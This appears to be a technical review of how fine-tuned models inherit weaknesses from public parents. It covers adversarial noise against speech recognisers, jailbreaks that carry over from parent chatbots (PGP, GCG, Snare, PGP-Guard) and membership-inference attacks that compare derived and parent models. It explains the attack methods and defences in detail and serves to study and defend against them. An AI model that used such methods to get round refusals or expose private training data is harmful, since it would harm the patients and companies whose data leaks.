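The rate can exceed 100%. If someone says "turn left" and the recogniser outputs five unrelated words, two are wrong and three are extra, so the rate is 5 ÷ 2 = 250%.

The added noise had about one five-hundredth of the power of the speech and sounded at most like a faint hiss in the pauses. It raised the fine-tuned models' average error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the adversary made no queries while preparing it. The method needs the complete recording to compute the noise, so it suits uploaded files better than live conversation.

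More fine-tuning did little to protect the recognisers. The researchers trained two of them on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. Between 30 hours and 1,000, the error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. Fully fine-tuned image classifiers resisted proxy attacks much better, probably because the recognisers still did the task their parents had learned, so fine-tuning did not need to change their response to sound as much.

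### Training against the parent's attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer finds the noise that would hurt the current model most and trains the model to transcribe the recording correctly anyway. For small noise δ, the model's loss (its error during training) changes by roughly

g · δ

where g is the gradient, a list showing how the loss responds to each sound sample. Suppose a recording had only two samples and g = (3, 4). Noise of length ε could raise the loss by as much as 5ε, by pointing in the same direction as g. Adversarial training tries to shrink both numbers.

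But an adversary who has only the parent can't see g, so they calculate the parent's gradient instead. If that points along (1, 0), they add noise in that direction, which raises the derived model's loss by only 3ε. To stop this adversary, the developer needs to shrink only the 3, not the 4.

Nafez and colleagues propose a defence, TransferBreaker, that builds on this. It uses the fixed public parent to generate noise and trains the derived model to ignore it. Because recordings have thousands of samples a second, ignoring only this noise is much easier than resisting noise in every direction, and should leave the model freer to learn the language. Training also penalises differences between the derived model's internal features for a noisy recording and the parent's features for the clean one.

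Across all four recognisers and three languages, TransferBreaker cut the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. On clean recordings, TransferBreaker raised the error rate from 16.4% to 18.9%, or about one more mistake in every 40 words, while standard adversarial training raised it to 20.3%.

A defence that trains against one attack can easily look better than it is, so the researchers also tried seven other attacks, including some designed to transfer well. None raised TransferBreaker's error rate by more than 3.6 percentage points in the settings they tested.

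### An adversary who knows the defence

A more capable adversary could read the paper, apply TransferBreaker to the same public parent and use the resulting proxy to generate the noise. Nafez and colleagues tested this by training proxies on public audiobooks, without the target's own recordings. The table averages their results for Polish and Portuguese on three recognisers, so its figures differ from the overall averages above.

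| How the developer trained the model | Clean recordings | Noise made on the parent | Noise made on a defended proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | Not applicable |
| Standard adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Noise from the parent only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only on noise made using the parent gave the best protection against that noise and the worst against noise made using the proxy. The model had learned to resist changes in the directions where the parent is weak, but the proxy's noise exploited other directions.

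The full method therefore adds a different kind of noise during training. The developer starts each calculation with the parent's gradient and gradually brings in the derived model's own, until the two count equally. The resulting noise tends to harm both models, which noise must do to transfer. Each time noise is needed, the developer chooses between this blended noise and the parent's noise at random, with equal probability.

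This lowered the error rate against the better-informed adversary to 43.1%, but raised it by one percentage point against the parent's noise. Standard adversarial training did nearly as well in this test, and a recogniser that makes more than four mistakes for every ten words is still of little use. TransferBreaker defends well against an adversary who simply downloads the parent, but is weak against one who trains a proxy.

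The protection is even weaker if the derived model's own weights leak. In four tests with noise made using the derived model itself, TransferBreaker's error rates were between 54.5% and 61.0%, similar to those of standard adversarial training. A developer who uses either method still has to keep the derived model's weights secret.

The defence also makes training much slower. On a single graphics card, one pass of training the medium-sized Whisper model on 30 hours of Polish recordings took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 with standard adversarial training and 5.20 with TransferBreaker. The researchers used four passes, so training with TransferBreaker took nearly 21 hours instead of less than two. A small firm can manage that once, and the finished recogniser runs as fast as before.

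## Jailbreaks that carry over from a parent language model

Developers train most chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions on building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model answer anyway. A company that adapts a public chatbot to write code or handle customers' questions usually keeps the chatbot's refusal training, including any gaps in it. An adversary can look for jailbreaks that work on the parent model and try them on the company's model.

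In a study first published in December 2025 and since revised, Tan and colleagues measured how often this works. Their adversary has the parent's weights but, as in the attacks on images and speech, does not query the derived model until the prompts are finished.

### Measuring what carries over

The study counts a prompt as transferring only if it works on both models:

transfer success rate = requests whose prompt works on the parent and the derived model ÷ all requests

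Suppose an adversary prepares one prompt for each of 100 requests. If 80 prompts work on the parent and 60 of those also work on the derived model, the rate is 60%. A prompt that fails on the parent counts as a failure even if it works on the derived model. The rate therefore depends on both how often the prompts work on the parent (80% here) and what share of those still work after fine-tuning (60 out of 80, or 75%).

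Tan and colleagues fine-tuned eight public chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. This gave 40 derived models. They then took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common test set. The parents and the derived models refused nearly all such requests when asked plainly.

The table compares GCG, a standard attack, with PGP, the researchers' own. Both use a model's weights to search for effective prompts, but PGP also uses information about which earlier prompts still worked after fine-tuning. The first three columns of figures are averages over the five derived models.

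| Parent | GCG with the derived model's weights | GCG with the parent only | PGP with the parent only | PGP's success on the parent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% | 87% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% | 96% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% | 100% |
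| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% | 100% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% | 99% |

On Llama 2 7B, the standard attack succeeded about half as often with only the parent's weights as it did with the derived model's weights. PGP, which also had only the parent's weights, succeeded more often than the standard attack did with the derived model's. The two attacks differ in quality, so this doesn't mean that the parent's weights are more useful than the derived model's. When AutoDAN, another established attack, had the derived models' weights, it beat PGP for four of the eight parents, including DeepSeek, where it had a success rate of 100% against PGP's 89%.

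Much of PGP's advantage comes from breaking the parent more often. GCG worked on Llama 2 7B for 45% of requests, and PGP worked for 87%. Of those successes, 54% of GCG's (24.4 ÷ 45) and 80% of PGP's (69.6 ÷ 87) still worked after fine-tuning. PGP broke the parent 1.9 times as often and its successes were 1.5 times as likely to carry over, which together account for its nearly threefold lead.

A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. To check its judgments, two people read 50 of the answers it had counted as successful attacks on a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 complied with the request but were vague or incomplete. If that sample is typical, PGP obtained seriously harmful answers to about half of the requests on that model, rather than the 69% counted by the language model.

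### Predicting which prompts survive

Tan and colleagues also asked whether the parent's internal state reveals which prompts will transfer. At each layer, a language model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, h. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

A positive score predicts that the prompt will transfer. For example, if h = (2, 1), w = (1, −3) and b = 0, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the probe predicts that the prompt will not transfer. The researchers fitted w and b using results from four derived models and tested the predictions on the fifth. For Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time from roughly the 15th layer onwards. This held even when the fifth model was the one trained on mathematics.

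How good 75% accuracy is depends on how many of the test prompts transfer. If half do, guessing is right 50% of the time. But only about a quarter of GCG's prompts transferred from Llama 2 7B, so on an unselected set, a probe that always predicted failure would be right about 76% of the time. The paper describes balancing the test set for a related probe, which predicts success on the parent alone, but doesn't clearly say whether this probe's test set was balanced too.

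Using the probe in the attack gives better evidence that the parent's internal state contains useful information about transfer. Giving the probe's predictions more weight raised PGP's transfer rate on one derived model from 56% to 66%, although the attack already worked more than half the time when those predictions had little weight.

### LoRA, further alignment and quantisation

The main experiments used full fine-tuning. The researchers then tried other common changes on models trained with Alpaca, one of the general instruction datasets.

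| How the derived model was made | Llama 2 7B | Average over eight parents |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 69% | 75.1% |
| LoRA | 72% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then further alignment | 62% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then 8-bit quantisation | 66% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantisation | 70% | 73.5% |

The LoRA adapters had only about 0.06% as many weights as the model, so the high rate is no surprise. Quantisation isn't meant to change the model's answers, and it made little difference on average. Further alignment, in which the model learns to give answers that people prefer, was the only change that lowered the rate for every parent, but about two thirds of requests still succeeded.

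### Limits of the experiment

All eight parents are old by the standards of late 2026. The newest, Qwen 2.5, came out in September 2024, so developers have had two years to improve refusal training. The parents' size is less of a problem, since most downloaded models are even smaller. The researchers also tested two models with 70 billion weights and found average rates of 59% and 55%, but they adapted these only with LoRA and acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that size might give different results.

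The fine-tuning was light, with each model going through its dataset only once. This took about 45 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on eight high-end processors. Varying the number of passes and the size of the training steps barely changed the result for one Llama 2 model. But a company that trains its model as heavily as Cursor says it did changes the parent far more than any of these tests did.

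Every parent model in the study had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Many developers start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and add the refusal training themselves. An adversary who downloads that base model has no refusals to test jailbreaks against. The study therefore shows that gaps in refusal training survive later fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, but not that a base model passes on such gaps when developers add the refusal training later.

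PGP also needs surrogates, other models fine-tuned from the same parent, to learn which prompts still work after fine-tuning. In the main tests, the four surrogates shared the target's training settings, and usually one had learned a similar task, though the task seems not to matter. Against a model trained on programming, the attack's success rate was 76% with three surrogates that had not been trained on programming, and 72% when one of the three had. The adversary doesn't need many surrogates either. Against another target, the success rate was 59% with one surrogate and 67% with three. But a real adversary would probably have to use surrogates from a public hub, whose training settings may differ from the target's, and the study offers little evidence about how well those would work.

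### Transfer from unrelated parents

If derived models inherit their parent's weaknesses, jailbreak prompts made on the wrong parent should do much worse. GCG's prompts did, but PGP's often worked on models descended from a different parent, with many success rates above 60%. Prompts made on Qwen 7B worked better on a descendant of DeepSeek than on Qwen's own descendant. Prompts made on the right parent usually worked best, but an adversary who guessed the wrong one could still expect many successes.

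In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer an explanation for why jailbreaks transfer between models. They ran 10,329 known jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and compared every pair of models. To measure similarity, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's internal representation. They counted two models as more similar when their sets of neighbours overlapped more.

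A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked reliably on the first model and if the two models were similar. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, though it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones. This fits the results for PGP. A fine-tuned model is normally very similar to its parent, so even a moderately strong jailbreak has a fair chance of working on both, while a very strong one can also work on an unrelated model.

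An adversary can also create similarity between models. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, which made the two more alike internally and helped jailbreaks transfer between them. An adversary who can query a service but can't get its parent model could therefore build a partial substitute, so keeping the parent secret makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

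The success rates in the two studies are not directly comparable. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt and judged success by the most harmful one. If a prompt works one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

so a weak prompt can look strong under this measure.

### Why Snare's adapted models resisted

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, report a seemingly opposite result. They made jailbreaks on three public models, and the success rate fell to zero on versions adapted with LoRA. The LoRA models in the previous study were vulnerable about three quarters of the time. Both studies included Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and both used rank-8 adapters on the same two kinds of matrix.

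The earlier adapters were trained on ordinary instructions, whereas Snare's are a defence against jailbreaks. Du and colleagues chose 100 rare tokens as traps and trained each adapter on harmful questions so that an automated search for jailbreaks would drift towards them. The search should then either fail or produce a prompt containing the rare tokens, which a simple check can detect. They also included ordinary instructions in the training to preserve the model's general abilities.

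Snare's transfer test used an attack that Tan and colleagues had also tested, so the results are roughly comparable. Tan and colleagues found that prompts made with this attack on the parent had transfer rates of 29.4% on ordinary descendants of Llama 3 8B and 35.8% on those of Qwen 2.5 7B. Snare's adapters reduced the transfer rate to zero. Du and colleagues didn't test PGP, a much stronger attack.

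The reported success rate of zero may also leave out some successful jailbreaks, because Snare's success rate normally excludes those that the check catches. The paper says that prompts made on the adapted models always fail on those same models, yet elsewhere it counts 91 successes in 300 attempts with this attack, all of them caught. Prompts made on the parent were unlikely to contain the traps, so most of those that were counted as failures probably did fail to jailbreak the adapted models. Some jailbreaks might still succeed if a developer installed the adapter without the check.

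Training a model to refuse more often is simpler but gave mixed results. Du and colleagues trained models this way on the same harmful questions, then attacked each tuned model using its own weights, a harder test than transfer from the parent. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 29% to 14% on Llama 3 8B and from 49% to 20% on Vicuna 13B, but stayed at about 61% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Snare reduced all three rates to 1% or less, again not counting the jailbreaks it caught. Snare also reduced general ability somewhat. Vicuna's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.6% to 50.4%, though the other two models lost less than two points.

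A small adapter can therefore block inherited jailbreaks if its developer trains it to. Ordinary fine-tuning for a task doesn't block them, so Snare's result is compatible with the high transfer rates found earlier.

### A secret rearrangement of the parent

Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against PGP. Filtering out unnatural text had no effect, because PGP's prompts are fairly natural language. Reminding the model to be safe lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B only from 69.6% to 64.8%. The most effective defence, which retrains the model to disrupt harmful internal states, still left the rate at 54.6%.

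The paper's own defence, PGP-Guard, reduced the transfer rate to 18.2%. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly rearranges the parent's weights without changing what the model computes. An adversary with the public parent then has a copy whose weights are arranged differently from those the developer fine-tuned. Across all eight parents, the average transfer rate fell from 75.9% to 26.1%.

One part of the rearrangement reorders the hidden units, the intermediate numbers inside a layer. Suppose a layer computes two hidden numbers, 2x and 3x, and outputs five times the first plus seven times the second, which is 10x + 21x = 31x. If the developer swaps the two hidden numbers and also swaps the 5 and the 7, the layer computes 21x + 10x, which is still 31x. The other part rescales the attention layers, which relate the words in a prompt to one another. It multiplies some weights by secret factors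 and divides the matching weights by the same factors, so the changes cancel.

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) designed the method, described in *Disrupting Model Merging*, to stop people from combining a published model with their own. Merging typically averages two models' weights position by position, so the order of the units matters. If two units have weights (1, 5) in one model and (1.2, 5.2) in the other, the average is (1.1, 5.1), which is close to both. If the first model's owner swaps its units, its weights become (5, 1) and the average is (3.1, 3.1), which resembles neither model. In one set of tests on image classifiers, the method cut the merged models' accuracy from 84% to 7%.

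A jailbreak is different because the adversary sends text, which the model processes through all its units regardless of their order. The adversary never refers to a unit by its position.

### What could produce the drop

Reordering alone can't explain the result, because it has no effect on ordinary training. Let θ be the parent's weights, P the reordering, g the gradient (how the error responds to each weight) and η the size of the training step. Normal training replaces θ with θ − ηg. In the reordered model, the gradient contains the same numbers in the new order, so one step gives

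Pθ − ηPg = P(θ − ηg).

The right-hand side is the normally trained model with its units reordered. The same holds after every later training step, and for optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each weight separately. With the same data and random choices, the protected and unprotected models would therefore give the same answers to every prompt, including jailbreaks, apart from tiny rounding differences.

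Rescaling weights before fine-tuning can lead to a different model than ordinary fine-tuning would have produced. Suppose the model uses only the product of two weights, q and k, and the developer doubles q and halves k. The error now responds half as strongly to changes in q, so a basic training step moves q half as far. That movement also counts for half as much on the original scale, so q changes at a quarter of its normal speed, while k changes four times as fast. Adam largely evens out step sizes, so with it q changes at roughly half its normal speed and k at roughly twice.

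But it would be surprising if this removed almost three quarters of the successful attacks on Llama 2 7B. Tan and colleagues found that changing the training steps for the whole model hardly affected transfer, although rescaling changes them unevenly. They also report that the protected models performed almost as well as normal ones on ordinary tasks, and slightly better on school mathematics (29.3% accuracy with the defence and 28.3% without it). If the defence changes training enough to remove most of the inherited weaknesses, it has remarkably little effect on ordinary tasks.

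Alternatively, the rescaling may not fully cancel. Llama models encode each word's position by rotating pairs of numbers between the two sets of attention weights that the defence rescales, so the scaling factors cancel only if they are the same for both numbers in a pair. The paper's equations leave out the rotation and allow a different factor for each number. If the researchers applied the equations as written, they changed the parent's behaviour before fine-tuning began, which could have broken some jailbreaks.

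The paper's explanation is that the rearrangement gives the derived model a different internal representation from the public parent's. The order and scale of the numbers do differ, but that doesn't explain why the same text should produce a different answer. The experiments always applied reordering and rescaling together, so the results can't show which one mattered.

One test used an adversary who guesses the secret arrangement, applies it to the parent and fine-tunes a surrogate. On three parents, the best of ten guesses for each task reached an average transfer rate of 29.9%, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary attack without guessing. Guessing may have failed to help much because the secret is hard to guess, or because the arrangement is irrelevant to the attack.

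A few experiments would separate these explanations. A model fine-tuned after reordering alone should be as vulnerable as an unprotected one, and a model fine-tuned after rescaling alone would show how much rescaling contributes. The researchers could also try PGP's original prompts on the rearranged Llama 2 7B before any fine-tuning. If the model's function is unchanged, the prompts should still work for about 87% of requests. Until someone runs these tests, the fall to 18.2% is promising but unexplained, and a developer shouldn't rely on the defence alone.

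Even if the defence works, it requires the derived model's weights to stay secret. Wei and colleagues showed that someone with the protected weights can match them against the public parent and undo most of the rearrangement. In their merging tests, this raised accuracy from 7% to 80%.

A separate filter model is easier to understand because it judges the request itself and doesn't depend on the chatbot's refusals. In Du and colleagues' tests, attacks that used the chatbot's own weights succeeded 53% of the time on average. Checking each request first with WildGuard, a public filter model, reduced this to nearly zero, but added 2.3 seconds per request and needed about 29 gigabytes of memory. Since WildGuard's weights are also public, an adversary could search for prompts that get past both models.

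## What the parent reveals about private fine-tuning data

Jailbreaks carry over because fine-tuning leaves so much of the parent unchanged. An adversary who wants to learn about the private training data looks at what changed. In the equation W = W₀ + ΔW, the parent's weights W₀ were trained without the private records, while the change ΔW depends largely on those records and partly on training settings and random choices. Comparing a derived model with its parent therefore removes most of what the model learned from public text and leaves mainly what it learned from the private data of the hospital or company that adapted it. This works even if nobody has tampered with the parent, but a supplier can also alter the parent to increase the leakage.

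The most studied attack is membership inference, in which an adversary tries to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The adversary already has the record or a good guess at it, but can still learn something new from the answer. For example, if a clinic trained its model only on notes about patients with HIV, confirming that one person's note was among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

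### Subtracting the parent

A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and training raises the probability of the texts in the training data. The simplest test would flag every text that the derived model finds probable. This often fails because some text is easy for any model to predict. The adversary can correct for this by subtracting the parent's result:

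score = log p(derived) − log p(parent)

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a public model on its notes, and an adversary tests two sentences. The probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | Parent | Derived model | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take one tablet twice a day." | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | ln 2 ≈ 0.7 |
| "Her hives began after the second mango." | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ | ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 |

Fine-tuning made the second sentence a thousand times more probable, which suggests that it was in the hospital's data. The first sentence changed little, because the parent already gave it nearly as high a probability as the derived model does. A test without the parent would pick the first sentence instead, because the derived model still gives it a probability two billion times higher than the second.

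A rise in a record's probability from the parent to the fine-tuned model doesn't prove that the record was in the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning on medical notes makes all medical notes more probable, including those of patients the hospital never treated. The adversary needs a threshold high enough to exclude this general rise. Comparing the two models also tends to miss records that were already in the parent's training data, since the parent assigns them a high probability too. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the two sets of training data don't overlap, which is reasonable for most hospital files.

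To calculate the score, the adversary needs the derived model's probability for each token of a text they choose. Lu and colleagues list Gemini and Grok among the services that provide token probabilities, but *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Hugging Face did not return enough information. Anyone who has the derived model's weights can calculate the probabilities directly.

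### Detecting members with few false alarms

Researchers often summarise a membership test by its AUC, the chance that a random member of the training data scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But an adversary who wants to accuse or expose a particular person needs to know how many members the test finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members.

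Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) measured both in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 texts from each of three collections, then tested whether attacks could tell these texts from 10,000 others in the same collection. The table gives the AUC, followed by the share of fine-tuning texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

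| Collection | Derived model only | Parent subtracted | Ilić and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (encyclopaedia) | 0.725, 4.1% | 0.810, 5.2% | 0.984, 66.3% |
| AG News (short news items) | 0.742, 2.0% | 0.773, 2.0% | 0.950, 39.4% |
| XSum (news articles) | 0.742, 5.5% | 0.961, 14.7% | 0.993, 82.6% |

Subtracting the parent's score improved the AUC every time, but on two collections it hardly helped to identify members with confidence. Most of that improvement came from the researchers' own attack, which also uses the parent but is limited to the tokens that the derived model gets wrong.

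Those tokens reveal more because fine-tuning raises a token's score most when the model had given it a low probability. When the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.05 if p is 0.95 and 0.98 if p is 0.02, although in the second case the model may still rank a different token higher after the step.

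The attack compares the log-probabilities that the parent and the fine-tuned model assign to the correct tokens at these positions, then divides the total of the increases by the total size of the decreases. If three such tokens changed by +1.2, +0.6 and −0.3, the result is 1.8 ÷ 0.3 = 6. If they changed by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.6, it is 1. The adversary runs the text once through each model and doesn't have to train anything.

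The researchers checked this explanation on the WikiText model. Among tokens the model got wrong, fine-tuning had raised the correct token's rank 69% of the time for members and 52% for non-members. Among tokens it got right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

In a separate test with texts of varying length, the non-members that the attack wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. It would therefore be risky to accuse someone of training on a short clinical note because the attack flagged it.

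### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and repeated passes

The way a developer adapts the parent greatly affects how much an attacker can learn about the private fine-tuning data. Ilić and colleagues applied their attack to three models adapted to XSum in both ways.

| Parent | Members detected after full fine-tuning | Members detected after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
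| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

These figures again allow 1% false positives. LoRA can change the weights in fewer ways, so it has less room to store individual texts. But its protection weakened as the models grew, and it also depends on the data. On AG News, for example, the attack detected 46.7% of the members in a LoRA version of Llama 2. The researchers tested only one LoRA setting, rank 16, so the results may not hold for others.

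Ran and colleagues tested LoRA models with eight older attacks that don't use the parent, and adapted six of them to use it. On Llama 2, the best AUC without the parent was 0.735 for news, 0.687 for chatbot conversations and 0.689 for medical exam questions. With the parent, it rose to 0.765, 0.721 and 0.775. On the news task, the parent generally worked better than substitutes, such as a model that the adversary trains on similar news.

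These models had gone through their data three times. After ten passes, the best attacks approached an AUC of 1, and on the chatbot data, attacks that didn't use the parent outperformed those that used it. The parent helps an attacker most when the developer has avoided overtraining. Fewer passes don't remove the risk, since Ilić and colleagues detected 54.1% of members in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL after a single pass.

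Keeping the parent secret would not stop an attack by Lu and colleagues, which tests whether a record was in the fine-tuning data without using the parent. The attack puts similar text in front of the record and measures how much this raises the record's probability under the fine-tuned model. The increase tends to be smaller if the model has already trained on the record. The attack reached an AUC of 0.942 on a medical dataset, and detected 51.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate on a news dataset.

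### How far to trust these tests

Ran and colleagues describe a serious flaw in many earlier membership tests. Publishers seldom disclose what their parent models were trained on, so researchers treated texts from before a model's cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members. A program could then tell many of them apart without using the model, for instance by looking for mentions of recent events. When researchers drew both groups from the same period and source, attacks on large pre-trained models did little better than guessing.

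The fine-tuning results above don't have this flaw. Ran et al. and Ilić et al. did the fine-tuning themselves, so they knew which texts were in the data, and they took the texts that weren't in it from the same collections. Fine-tuned models are also easier targets, because the private dataset is small and the model is usually trained on each record several times.

A real adversary would still have difficulty setting the threshold. The researchers could set theirs for 1% false positives because they had thousands of known non-members. Someone attacking a hospital's model would need similar notes that the hospital had left out of its training data. If they used another hospital's notes instead, every note in the first hospital's style might score above the threshold, whether or not the model had trained on it.

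False positives can also outnumber correct identifications when members are rare. Suppose an adversary tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the data. The attack on the WikiText model would correctly flag about 66 people and wrongly flag 99. With a stricter threshold that allows 0.1% false positives, it detected 14% of members, so it would correctly flag 14 people and wrongly flag about 10. Against the fully fine-tuned Llama 2, it detected 98.1% of members at the same false-positive rate. It would then correctly flag 98 people and wrongly flag about 10, which is accurate enough to do real harm.

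The tests may also understate the danger because they used public text, some of which was probably in the parents' own training data. That overlap weakens the comparison with the parent, and private records would not have the same problem.

### Recovering phrases by comparing two models

Membership inference needs a candidate text, but *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2019) showed that an adversary can also search for phrases without knowing them in advance. The adversary scores a phrase by how much more probable each of its tokens is under the newer model than under the older one. They start with single words, extend each with every possible next word, keep the highest-scoring phrases and repeat.

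In one experiment, the older model was trained on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, and the newer one on the same comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search using both models returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase occurs six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the newer model didn't return it in the top 10,000 results.

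Other phrases were harder to recover. "Israel allows freedom of religion", which occurs three times in the messages, ranked 788th when the adversary supplied the first two words and 55th when the adversary supplied three. The search also produced phrases that never occur in the messages, such as "Saudi troops surrounded village". Seven of the ten phrases whose scores the paper compares are of this kind. An adversary could learn the subject of the private data from such results, but could not assume that any particular phrase appears in it.

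The researchers also planted invented sentences in the training data. Five-word sentences of rare words left a strong signal even when they made up only one token in a million. This is worrying for medical notes, where a rare name or drug may be what the patient wants to keep private.

The models were small even for 2019, and in the newsgroup search the newer model was trained from random weights. Fine-tuning from the older model raised the scores of the planted sentences further. The same comparison works between two versions of a derived model. If a company retrains its model without a customer's data after a deletion request, anyone who kept the old version may be able to recover that data by comparing the two.

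Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found two easy ways to reduce the leakage. A service can return only its few most probable next tokens, which hides most of the changes. A developer can also continue training on public text after the private data. In one test, this reduced a planted sentence's score from 3.27 to 0.26 out of 5. Neither measure guarantees protection, and the second may also weaken what the model learned from the private data.

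### Finding substitute data from the weights

An adversary who has both models' weights can calculate ΔW directly. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) uses ΔW to choose public texts that would have a similar effect to the private data. The method calculates how training on each public text would change the weights, then looks for a set of texts whose combined changes point in the same direction as ΔW.

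Choosing texts by how well each one matches ΔW on its own gives poor results. Suppose a model has two weights and ΔW is (3, 3). Three texts would change the weights by (3, 0), (2.9, 0.1) and (0, 2.9). The first two each match ΔW slightly better than the third, but together they give (5.9, 0.1), which barely changes the second weight. The first and third give (3, 2.9), which is almost exactly the direction of ΔW. The method therefore adds one text at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen. To save computation, it considers only the model's last layer.

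The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on three classification tasks. They then chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, labeled them with the fine-tuned model, and trained a new model on the labeled passages.

| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | The real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia topics (14 classes) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
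| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The percentages are the new model's accuracy. On news topics, training on the substitute data closed nearly two thirds of the accuracy gap between training on random passages and training on the real data. Substitutes this effective are a commercial threat to a company whose main asset is a carefully assembled dataset.

This result is much weaker evidence of a threat to privacy. The method found text that could substitute for the private data, but it did not reconstruct anyone's record. The chosen passages came from Wikipedia and contained none of the private texts. By the researchers' own measures, they were only slightly more similar to the real data than random passages were. On the news task, vocabulary overlap was 85% for the chosen passages and 82% for random ones.

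The risk is greater if the adversary's collection includes the private records. When Morris and colleagues mixed real training texts into the public ones, the chosen set became more similar to the real training data as the share of real texts grew. Someone with a large stolen archive might use this method to narrow down which files a company had trained on, then apply a membership test to each remaining file.

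### Inferring the parent's own training data

A fine-tuned model can also leak its parent's private training data. Suppose a hospital trains a parent model on its patients' records and shares the weights with a partner, which fine-tunes them and offers the result as a service. Even if the hospital has never let outsiders query its own model, they might still learn who the hospital's patients were by querying the partner's service.

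Early studies disagreed about whether derived models leak membership of the parent's data. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) found no such leak in derived image classifiers, while *FaceLeaks* (2020) reported an AUC of up to 0.71 using only queries to the derived model. The first study's attack may just have been too weak, and later work supports the second result.

*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines all the probabilities that a derived classifier returns. One parent model was trained on pictures that included dugongs, and its descendants sorted pictures into other categories. Including a particular dugong picture in the parent's training data raised the probabilities that the descendants gave to "elephant" and "platypus" for that picture, but hardly affected the probability of "scissors".

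To learn such patterns, the adversary trains shadow models, which imitate the whole process from pre-training to fine-tuning. About half of them have the picture in their pre-training data. The adversary then trains a small classifier to tell from a model's answers whether the picture was in its pre-training data, and applies the classifier to the real service. The experiments used 128 shadow models for each target.

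| Parent's data and derived task | Weights retrained | Members detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, then broader categories of the same pictures | Output layer only | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | Output layer only | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 90% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100, then breeds of pet | All | 2.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, then Caltech 101 | Output layer only | 41.5% |
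| Tiny ImageNet, then Caltech 101 | 96% | 20.6% |

For comparison, an established attack on the parents detected 22.9% for CIFAR-100 and 60.1% for Tiny ImageNet. Fine-tuning hid part of the information, and hid more when it changed more weights or when the new task was less similar. The strongest results are still alarming for a parent trained on patients' scans.

The adversary must know the architecture and training method and have data similar to both datasets. Training 128 copies is affordable for a small image model but not for a large language model. Abascal and colleagues therefore started from one public language model and only fine-tuned copies of it, detecting 8.8% of members on one task and 4.2% on another. However, the paper describes training the membership classifier on labelled outputs for all the texts in the test, so some of its success may have come from recognising texts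 whose labels it had already seen.

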